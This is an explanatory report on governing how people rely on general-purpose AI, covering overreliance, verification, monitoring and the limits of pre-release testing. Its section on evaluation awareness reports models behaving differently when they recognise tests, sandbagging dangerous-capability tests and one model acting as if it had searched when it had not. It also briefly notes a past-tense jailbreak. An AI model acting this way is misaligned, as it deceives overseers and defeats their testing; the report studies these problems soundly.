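# Governing how people and organisations rely on general-purpose AI: user education, checking of outputs, monitoring and institutional oversight

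## What does it mean to govern AI at the point of use?

General-purpose AI is built on a model that people can instruct in ordinary language to do a very wide range of tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company can test what a model can do before releasing it, and these capability evaluations take up much of the debate about AI safety. But a good deal of the harm comes later, when somebody believes a wrong answer, passes it on or lets it stand as a decision. Governing AI at the point of use means managing what people do with the outputs, who checks them, who monitors the results and who is responsible for any harm.

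### One model, three uses

Suppose three people use exactly the same AI model. A woman asks it to draft a letter to an old friend, a lawyer asks it for precedents to put in a court filing, and a hospital doctor on a night shift opens a summary of a patient's record in software that runs on the model. In each case, the text reads well but contains one mistake.

In the letter, the AI gives the wrong year for a holiday the woman and her friend took together. The woman was there, so she will probably notice when she reads the draft. If she doesn't, her friend will be puzzled for a moment. She relies on the output, she checks it, and nearly all of the small harm from a mistake falls on her.

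The lawyer relies on a precedent that no court ever decided, and through her so do a client, an opponent and a judge. Lawyers could easily check whether a case is in the law reports, but they skip this step. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case of June 2023, a lawyer filed precedents that ChatGPT had fabricated. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the list at about 712 decisions, some 90% of them from 2025, and reported complaints from judges that the fakes distract from the merits of the cases. By 10 October 2026 the total was 2,184, according to the company Vaquill. The list covers only fakes that a court noticed and wrote about, so it can't show how often lawyers file them, and some of the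 growth may come from judges looking harder. It does show that the problem has continued after the first responses to it, which included standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses, according to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*

In the doctor's case, the software's summary of a record hundreds of pages long leaves out the patient's allergy to penicillin. She cannot detect the omission from the summary alone, because it looks just like the summary of a patient without the allergy. To find the error she would have to read the record, which is the work the hospital bought the software to spare her. The error hurts the patient, who never sees the summary and may not know it exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*, a law firm's reprint of one of the explanatory notes to the European Union's AI Act, states that use of a system "may affect persons other than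 the deployer".

The same general-purpose model can pose very different risks in different uses. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that, as a result, rules aimed at the model tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Hiring and credit-scoring tools, each built for one task, raise similar worries about fairness and transparency, so one set of rules can cover both. A general-purpose model may write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, where the worries are unsuitable content, invented facts and security holes. These uses share little beyond the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it, which are poor guides to harm.

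Wang and colleagues allow an exception for rules triggered by a model's technical properties where rules about use are impractical, where the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and where the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. They have in mind dangers such as help with building a biological weapon, where a remedy after the event would come too late. None of the three uses above comes close to meeting those conditions. Even within one hospital, evidence about one use may not apply to another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a system that drafts messages for a clinician to review, where a good record at drafting does not establish that the system can safely advise patients on its own.

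### Provider, deployer and user

Three roles recur in this subject. The *provider* is the company that develops an AI model or system and makes it available to others. The *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities, such as a hospital, a law firm or a police force. The *user* is the person who gives the AI a task and receives its output, at work or in private life.

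European law defines these roles slightly differently. Under the AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a deployer can be an individual, but not someone using AI for a personal, non-professional purpose. A lawyer who practises alone is therefore both a deployer and a user, while the woman with her letter is not a deployer. The article contains 68 definitions but does not define "user".

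What each party can see and change matters more than the labels. The provider knows how it trained the model and how the model performed in tests. It can retrain the model, make it refuse certain requests, or have it express doubt more often, but it cannot see the patient. The hospital knows its wards, staffing and complaints. It decides which tasks the software may do and how many minutes a doctor has for each record, but it cannot look inside the model. The doctor sees both the summary and the patient. She can question the summary, check it or discard it, but she can't change the model or add time to her night shift.

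Often there is a fourth party, a software firm that builds the hospital's product on another company's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information passes down such a chain in hiring under the AI Act. The model's provider documents the model for the software firm, the firm gives the personnel department instructions for use, and the department tells applicants what part the AI played in the decision. Each party depends on the information that the one above it chose or was required to pass on.

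Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that typically nobody sees the whole chain of components. They imagine an employer offering its staff a chatbot for mental health support. An employee types that he is feeling overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier bought from another company labels the case a "crisis", and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match. His moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report on file, even though each party could inspect its own component and find it working.

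Duties are more useful when given to people who can carry them out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software providers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end-users, and that this weakens it "when responsibility is decoupled from practical control". If a hospital requires doctors to verify every AI-generated summary but allows them only four minutes a patient, the policy shifts blame to the doctors without reducing the risk.

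### Trust, reliance and four possible outcomes

People often speak of trusting AI when they mean relying on it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later research still draws on, defines trust as the attitude that something or someone will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, such as acting on the output or handing over the task. Beliefs shape attitudes, which in turn shape intentions, but circumstances can prevent people from acting on those intentions, as when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on.

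Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. For example, a lawyer who says in surveys that she distrusts chatbots may still file a chatbot's citations to meet a midnight deadline. Asking people how much they trust AI is therefore a weak way to find out what they will do with it.

An output can be right or wrong, and a person can accept or reject it. Reliance goes wrong in two of these four cases, when the person accepts a wrong output or rejects a right one. Here are all four for the doctor and her summary.

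| | The doctor accepts the summary | The doctor rejects the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **The summary is right** | Appropriate reliance: she prescribes safely and saves time | Underreliance: she loses time, or misses a warning that was correct |
| **The summary is wrong** | Overreliance: she prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient | Appropriate rejection: she goes back to the record and finds the allergy |

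*Overreliance* is accepting an output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader sense that also covers delegating a task that the AI should not be given. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. It gets less attention but can also be fatal. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who dismisses an accurate diagnosis because it came from an AI.

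This division predates chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, studying automation of the kind found in cockpits and control rooms, called overreliance *misuse* and the neglect of useful automation *disuse*. Misuse in this sense does not imply malice, though in current writing on AI the word usually does. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

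Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which even a decent alarm can produce in large numbers. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have a dangerous infection, and that an alarm catches 9 of them but also sounds for one in ten of the healthy patients. The result is 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. A nurse who has learned to doubt the alarm is right eleven times out of twelve, but when the nurse is wrong, a patient may die. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, describes a nurse who dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex after weeks of false ones. In a companion scene, a novice delays reporting that a patient is getting worse because the system has flagged nothing.

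The novice shows *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes the standard definition: the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The doctor with the incomplete summary is at risk of the second kind.

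The table leaves out several things, including what the person would have done alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a stricter scheme, which counts overreliance only when the person started with the right answer and gave it up for the machine's wrong one. If the doctor would have missed the allergy anyway, this scheme does not count her error as overreliance, although the outcome for the patient is the same.

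A good score also doesn't prove good judgement. Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95% of the time will land in the top left-hand cell on most days without ever having told a good output from a bad one. Raees and Papangelis call this merely complying, and reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Text is harder to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's answer may be partly right, and a reader may accept one sentence and reject the next. A filing with nine real precedents and one invented one needs a separate judgement on each. The private letter may have no right answer to measure against, so the only sensible test is whether it did what the writer wanted.

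Still, the four cases are useful for assessing any proposed remedy. A warning that makes people more suspicious of every output will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake does more harm in the particular use.

### The irony of automation

An obvious response to all this is to put a competent person in charge of the machine. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about chemical plants and aircraft, is the classic warning about that idea. Engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

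Monitoring a machine and taking over from it both get harder once the machine does the rest of the work. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

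Her sharpest point is that the plant installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, then asked the operator to check its decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she concluded. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which the next generation could not be expected to have. This loss of skill is now called *deskilling*.

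Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to doctors and lawyers. The operators she described might have seconds to act, while a lawyer usually has hours and a law library, and checking whether a case exists takes far less skill than stabilising a reactor. A doctor's position is closer to the operators'. If she reads summaries for ten years, she may lose the skill of finding what matters in a full record, which she needs to check a summary. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review three decades later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies them to AI agents, which carry out many steps and take actions with tools, with little human direction in between.

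### The remedies, and who carries them

*Teaching users* means explaining what AI does badly and when to doubt it. This takes users' time and attention, and if the users are a deployer's staff, the deployer gives up the hours they spend in training. *Verification* means checking an output against something else, such as a source, a test or an independent judgement. The user has to do this work too, though a provider can make it easier, for instance by linking each line of a summary to the page of the record it came from.

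*Human oversight* covers any arrangement that lets people watch, approve, correct or stop an AI system. *Supervision of agents* is one form of it, in which a person approves, corrects or stops a system while it acts. Mitchell and colleagues hold that the burden of this supervision falls almost entirely on users, and that companies tell users to review and double-check but don't give them the means to do it well.

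*Monitoring of use* moves the work to providers and deployers, who collect and study evidence of how people use a released system and what happens as a result. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, sorts monitoring into six kinds, ranging from checking whether the system still works as intended to studying its large-scale effects on people. Users lose some privacy, because somebody has to look at what they typed.

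*Institutional checking* means checks that do not depend on the individual user, such as audit, second review, professional discipline, appeal and withdrawal of permission. Deployers and professional bodies are responsible for it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends that an organisation name in advance who can suspend a system. It also recommends building any limits on the system's use into screens and staff procedures, because a limit that exists only in the technical documents may change very little on a hospital ward.

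*Legal duties* can fall on anyone in the chain. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one American state's court rules that requires those who file to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Other duties bind providers and deployers. Enforcing any of these duties takes proof, and *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists what developers and deployers typically have and a claimant lacks, including access to the model, its documentation, the logs of its use and the expertise to read them. To prove a claim, the patient with the penicillin allergy would need the hospital's records of what the summary contained that night, and would have to know to ask for them.

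## Why is testing a model before release not enough?

In a capability evaluation, the developer usually gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, marks the answers and reports a score. A set that many developers share is called a *benchmark*. Companies and governments rely partly on these scores when they decide whether a model is fit for release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that the scores do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system will be in the real world, and calls this the "evaluation gap".

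More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and its finding has wide support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the same gap for AI agents, whose benchmark results overstate what they can reliably do in real tasks. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that the gap must close, even though the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in different ways. There is less agreement about how to close it. One option is to build better tests, and another is to put more of the effort into the period after release, when people are using the system.

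### No one can list the uses in advance

With older AI systems, the developer knew the task. To test a system that predicts whether borrowers will repay, a bank can keep some past loans out of the training data, have the system predict their outcomes, and count the errors. Wang and colleagues point out that such a test has a clear target, that it covers the kind of case the system will meet, and that others can repeat it. A general-purpose model has no single task, so its testers have to use substitute tests, often multiple-choice questions about language or reasoning, and hope that a model that scores well will also be good at tasks like summarising a patient's record. It may not be, especially after a software firm has retrained it on medical notes or added its own instructions.

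Small changes to a test also change the scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of tests. On the multiple-choice versions, models scored 20 percentage points lower on resisting sycophancy (the habit of telling users what they want to hear) and 5 points lower on avoiding bias, but 9 points higher on general knowledge. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found a 24-point gap in sycophancy scores between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. Real users write both kinds of prompt, and testers don't know beforehand in what proportions.

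Testing before release can also miss faults that nobody thought to test for. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI was not tracking that behaviour at the time. Safeguards can fail just as unexpectedly. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which people got past a model's refusals just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

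### Ability is uneven, and users cannot see where

Testing a model on a few tasks does not reliably show how it will perform on others, because its ability is uneven. The best-known evidence is a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which some management consultants worked with AI and others without it. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports that AI improved performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its ability. On a complex managerial task beyond its ability, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to produce a correct solution than those who worked without it, according to *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026). Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of the AI's ability a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look alike can fall on opposite sides of it.

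Skilled professionals did worse on the managerial task with the AI than without it. A test of the AI alone could not have shown this, though it might have shown that the AI failed the task. The effect on the professionals matters more to anyone deciding whether to give them the AI.

The 19-point figure is out of date because it comes from 2023 models. Later work suggests that the frontier has moved a long way but is still jagged. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 615 questions drawn from business cases. Scores were close to the maximum on well-defined explanation and mathematical analysis, but averaged 70.9% on identifying opportunities for a business or organisation. All three models scored 70% or less on only 43 of the questions. Users don't know which of the three answers is best, but someone who always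 picked it would score 92.8%, 4.5 points more than the best single model, because the models' failures only partly overlap.

Other gaps in ability are much larger. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models in July 2026, solved nine (10.6%). Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and coding tests, solved 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. That is a tiny comparison group, but each person scored above 94%, so testing more people would hardly change the result. Newer models may well do better at these puzzles, as they did on the consultants' task.

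Uneven performance would matter less if users could tell where a system is unreliable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats this as a problem of discovery, in which people gain from a system only if they can find the areas where it is reliable and avoid the others. Suppose that software summarises 95% of patient records correctly and that all its mistakes occur in records containing scanned letters. A doctor who knew this could check only those records, but one who knew only the 95% figure would have to check every record or accept the risk of a mistake in any of them.

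### Putting people into the test

Most benchmarks don't involve a real user. The tester supplies a complete, clearly worded question and marks the reply, but a real person seeking medical advice may leave out an important symptom, misread the answer or ignore it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that developers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

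A test with human participants measures what the person and the AI achieve together. *ChatBench* (2025) has people work with a chatbot on questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Their results can then be compared with those of the chatbot alone. The consultant experiment added another important comparison, with people who had no AI. A hospital could test its AI summaries in the same way by giving one group of doctors the full records and another group the records plus AI summaries, some with a planted omission, and then comparing what they prescribe. This would show whether doctors notice that a summary has left out an allergy, which scoring the summary alone cannot show.

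These trials take time and money, so developers often use a second language model to play the user, but it is a poor substitute. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 tasks from a benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulated users gave more information at the start, objected less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more generously than people did. An agent that does well with simulated users may therefore do worse with real customers who are vague and annoyed.

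The mismatch also depends on who the real customer is. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), researchers at UC Irvine and the AI company Cohere recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. They were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Speakers of African American Vernacular English also had less success with the agents than speakers of Standard American English, a difference that an average score would hide.

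Human trials also have weaknesses. Participants know that no patient will die if they are careless, and if a trial takes a year, nobody may be using the model by the time it ends. Trials are most worthwhile when a particular group of people will use a system for a particular high-stakes task, and least practical as a general check on everything a model might do.

### When a model can recognise a test

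All testing relies on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. Many models can now tell the two apart, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Test results can therefore be too favourable or too unfavourable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences.

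In 2025, Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and had models classify them. The main result, as Konrad and colleagues report it, was that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reached an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for people.

AUC, also written AUROC, measures how well a judge ranks test transcripts above real ones. It is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUC of about 0.83 means it would put about 83 pairs in 100 in the right order. A judge that called every transcript a test would score 0.5, because every pair would be a tie.

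In September 2026 Li and colleagues published newer figures for 12 models and 746 transcripts. They asked a model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to come from a real need, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

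Gemini 2.5 Pro's results differed between the two studies because the transcripts and questions were different, not because the model got worse. Such choices can change results by more than the models differ from one another. For instance, every model that Li and colleagues tested was more likely to accept a conversation as real if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the AI's side. The upward trend within their study is therefore better evidence than any comparison with Needham and colleagues' figures.

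A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may not act on it. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, when asked directly, classified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. They also found that, without prompting, the model reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples from tests of misaligned behaviour such as scheming, and in 0.12% of real conversations. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity linked to evaluation awareness.

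This matters most for tests of conduct and dangerous skills, where a model might not show its usual behaviour or full ability. Konrad and colleagues point to experiments showing that developers can train or prompt a language model to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. By contrast, a model that overlooks an allergy because it handles long records badly will probably overlook it in a test too.

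OpenAI has responded by building a test from real use. Williams and colleagues take people's conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each off after a user's message and let the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the bad replies. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. GPT-5.2 also flagged these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it flagged real ones.

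Overall, the method predicted GPT-5.4's behaviour no better than simply assuming it would misbehave as often as the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of the calculator trick per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. It examines only the model's replies, so it cannot show whether users believed them. It also needs a large store of past conversations, so even the best available test before release depends on evidence from use.

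### The case for guarding the model itself

A critic of the shift towards governing use could argue that some harms do not come from misplaced trust in AI. Someone who wants a model to write malicious code will already check that it works, and teaching them to verify it better would make them more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. An agent can also cause harm without anyone believing a false statement. If it deletes a company's records halfway through a long task, a warning to double-check its answers would not have prevented the loss.

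Some harm is also permanent, which is why Wang and colleagues make their exception for dangers such as biological weapons. Testing for these dangers has already changed what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to their models before release because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

Developers lose all control of some models when they release them. A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. If a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall published weights, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that much of the use is unmonitored. No one can supervise everyone who downloads such a model, though a hospital that runs one can still supervise its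 own doctors.

Fixing faults before release can also be more efficient. A few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them. A developer who finds the fault before release corrects it once, whereas otherwise thousands of hospitals and law firms each have to discover it with less information than the developer had.

A focus on use may give developers an excuse for weak testing. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company which delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, while much of the harm falls on other people. Such a company has an incentive to agree that safety depends on how customers use the product, which raises the criticism that developers push responsibility onto users. The checks that are supposed to follow release may also be missing. Konrad and colleagues, who want regulators to authorise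 particular uses rather than models, themselves cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States. In that review, only 9.0% of the approval documents contained a prospective study of how the device performed once on the market.

These arguments rule out replacing testing with better user habits, but they don't show that testing is good enough for the risks in question. Williams and colleagues' own example implies that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If each of the 700 million weekly users counted by Bengio and colleagues held one conversation a week, that failure would occur about 70 times a week. A model's ability to recognise a test also undermines the results most when the test is for dangerous skills. The critic is right that these risks call for testing,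 but reassuring results deserve less confidence here than for any other risks.

### Which risks each stage can reach

Testing before release can detect traits that a model carries into every use, such as knowledge of pathogens or a tendency to comply with harmful requests. It can also catch common faults while they are still easy to correct. For models with published weights, testing before release is the developer's only chance to prevent misuse by strangers.

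Testing the model cannot show whether a doctor with four minutes per patient will notice a missing allergy, or whether a lawyer will look up a precedent before filing it. Those risks depend on the task, the person and the time available. A trial with people can reveal some of them before a hospital adopts the software. The rest can be found only by monitoring the software in use, as the NIST report describes.

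The two stages overlap where a provider runs the model on its own computers. The provider can then monitor a criminal's requests, and can close his account or strengthen a safeguard after release. Later checks can therefore still address misuse if the weights stay private and the harm is slow enough to interrupt.

Neither testing before release nor monitoring afterwards deals well with a severe failure that is too rare to appear in tests and too fast to stop once it begins. Bengio and colleagues expect some incidents to get past every safeguard, so they also discuss measures that have little to do with the model or its users, such as strengthening critical infrastructure to absorb the damage.

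## How readily do people accept wrong answers from AI?

Researchers measure how often people accept wrong answers from AI by showing them a mixture of correct outputs and planted errors, then counting how many of each they accept. In three recent experiments with logic puzzles, people who consulted a chatbot accepted roughly three-quarters of its wrong answers.

### Planting errors and counting them

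An experiment of this kind yields two rates:

> overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs shown
>
> underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs shown

Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 100 summaries, having planted an omission in 20 of them. She accepts 12 of the 20 faulty summaries and rejects 4 of the 80 sound ones, so her overreliance rate is 60% and her underreliance rate is 5%. A single accuracy score would hide her overreliance, because she would score 84% and a colleague who approved everything unread would score 80%.

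These rates don't account for what the person would have answered without the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that do, in which people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Switch fraction* is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. *Weight of advice* suits numerical estimates, and is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the AI gives 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. People rarely write down an answer before they open a chatbot, however, and having to give one may make them think harder than usual.

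Reliance is harder to measure in long conversations. For example, a chatbot may shape how a lawyer frames her argument well before it offers a sentence she could accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing users' drafts with their final texts and recording whether users open the sources a chatbot cites. When people turn to a chatbot for comfort or company, researchers may have no wrong answer to plant.

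### Three experiments with a faulty chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question in the test has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

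A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory, and a random two-thirds had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles.

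The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments. The two right-hand columns include people who had the chatbot but didn't consult it.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Third experiment, no pay or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Third experiment, pay and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

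Shaw and Nave report that in their first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, although the fall was closer to 14. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, against 65% for people without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

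Press reports say that people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers 80% or 73% of the time, and both figures come from a paper by Shaw and Nave. Both count only the trials in which the person consulted the chatbot. The 80% is from the first experiment alone, while the 73% pools all the experiments, including people whom Shaw and Nave paid for accuracy or put under time pressure. People rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 20% of the pooled trials, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7%. In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot and accepted its answer in about 42% of all the trials where it was set to be wrong.

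Even the 80% overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot gave the same wrong answer that the puzzle suggested, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed it would have written "10 cents" anyway. The 14-point loss is a better measure of harm because people were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not. That loss is an average over everyone who had it, including those who didn't consult it. If having the chatbot available made no difference when people didn't consult it, the loss in trials where they did was about 27 points.

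Shaw and Nave call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They infer this from the answers people gave, so someone who carefully weighed the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing also counts as having surrendered.

The third experiment, with 450 people from an online panel, tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42% of its wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. The paid group also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% against 88%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

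People given pay and feedback still followed 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, even though the feedback repeatedly showed them its mistakes. Pay and feedback also made people much better at solving the puzzles unaided. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group scored 19 points lower than without a chatbot, while the unpaid group scored 12 points lower. Each person attempted only one puzzle without a chatbot, so the difference between the two drops may be partly noise, but the payments clearly didn't remove the harm.

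Shaw and Nave acknowledge that solving puzzles in a single session differs greatly from working in a hospital or a law firm. Participants had little to lose, no colleague to ask and no record to consult. Trials on physicians come closer to professional work. The puzzles are still useful for studying reliance because anyone who works through the sums can catch the error without special knowledge, whereas a doctor looking for a missing allergy has a harder job.

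### What happens as the AI gets better

The chatbot in these experiments was wrong about half the time, far more often than a current model would be on such puzzles. Shaw and Nave's rounded figures allow a rough estimate for other levels of accuracy. If the AI is right with probability *p*, people gain 25 points with that probability and lose 15 points the rest of the time:

> average gain = 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) percentage points

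The gain is zero when the AI is right 37.5% of the time (*p* = 0.375), and people would do better without an AI that is right less often. At *p* = 0.95, the average gain is 23 points.

This estimate assumes that people rely on the AI to the same degree however accurate it is. If so, a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but its users are no more likely to catch any particular one. For example, someone might ask the AI 1,000 questions and accept 80% of its wrong answers. She would accept 40 of 50 mistakes if the AI is right 95% of the time, and 8 of 10 if it is right 99% of the time.

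The share of wrong answers that people accept may rise as AI improves, because someone who has seen a hundred good answers in a row has less reason to check the next one. Assuming that this share stays constant is therefore probably too optimistic. No one in Shaw and Nave's experiments used a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, so their data cannot show whether the share rises.

If all mistakes are equally serious, people should accept more of AI's answers. Anyone who copied every answer from an AI that is right 95% of the time would score 95%. People who behaved like the participants in the first experiment would score only about 69%, because those participants often ignored the chatbot or overruled it when it was right.

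But some mistakes do more harm than others. At *p* = 0.95, the AI's right answers add 23.75 points to the average and its wrong answers take away 0.75. The AI would therefore do harm on balance if each extra mistake did more than about 32 times as much harm as each extra correct answer did good. A wrong year in a letter to a friend will never be that harmful, but giving penicillin to an allergic patient easily could be, if a correct summary saves the doctor only a few minutes.

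### Why wrong answers get through

One reason people accept wrong answers is that, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, language models can state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones, and readers take a plain statement as a sign of certainty. People often hesitate when they are unsure of a fact, and listeners use the hesitation as a clue. Training may make the problem worse, because developers adjust their models using ratings from people, who often prefer a confident reply whether or not it is correct. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently, but they did not compare it with a hesitant one, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from its confidence.

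Checking also takes effort. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), notes that people usually know when they have finished making something, but find it harder to tell when to stop checking. They don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

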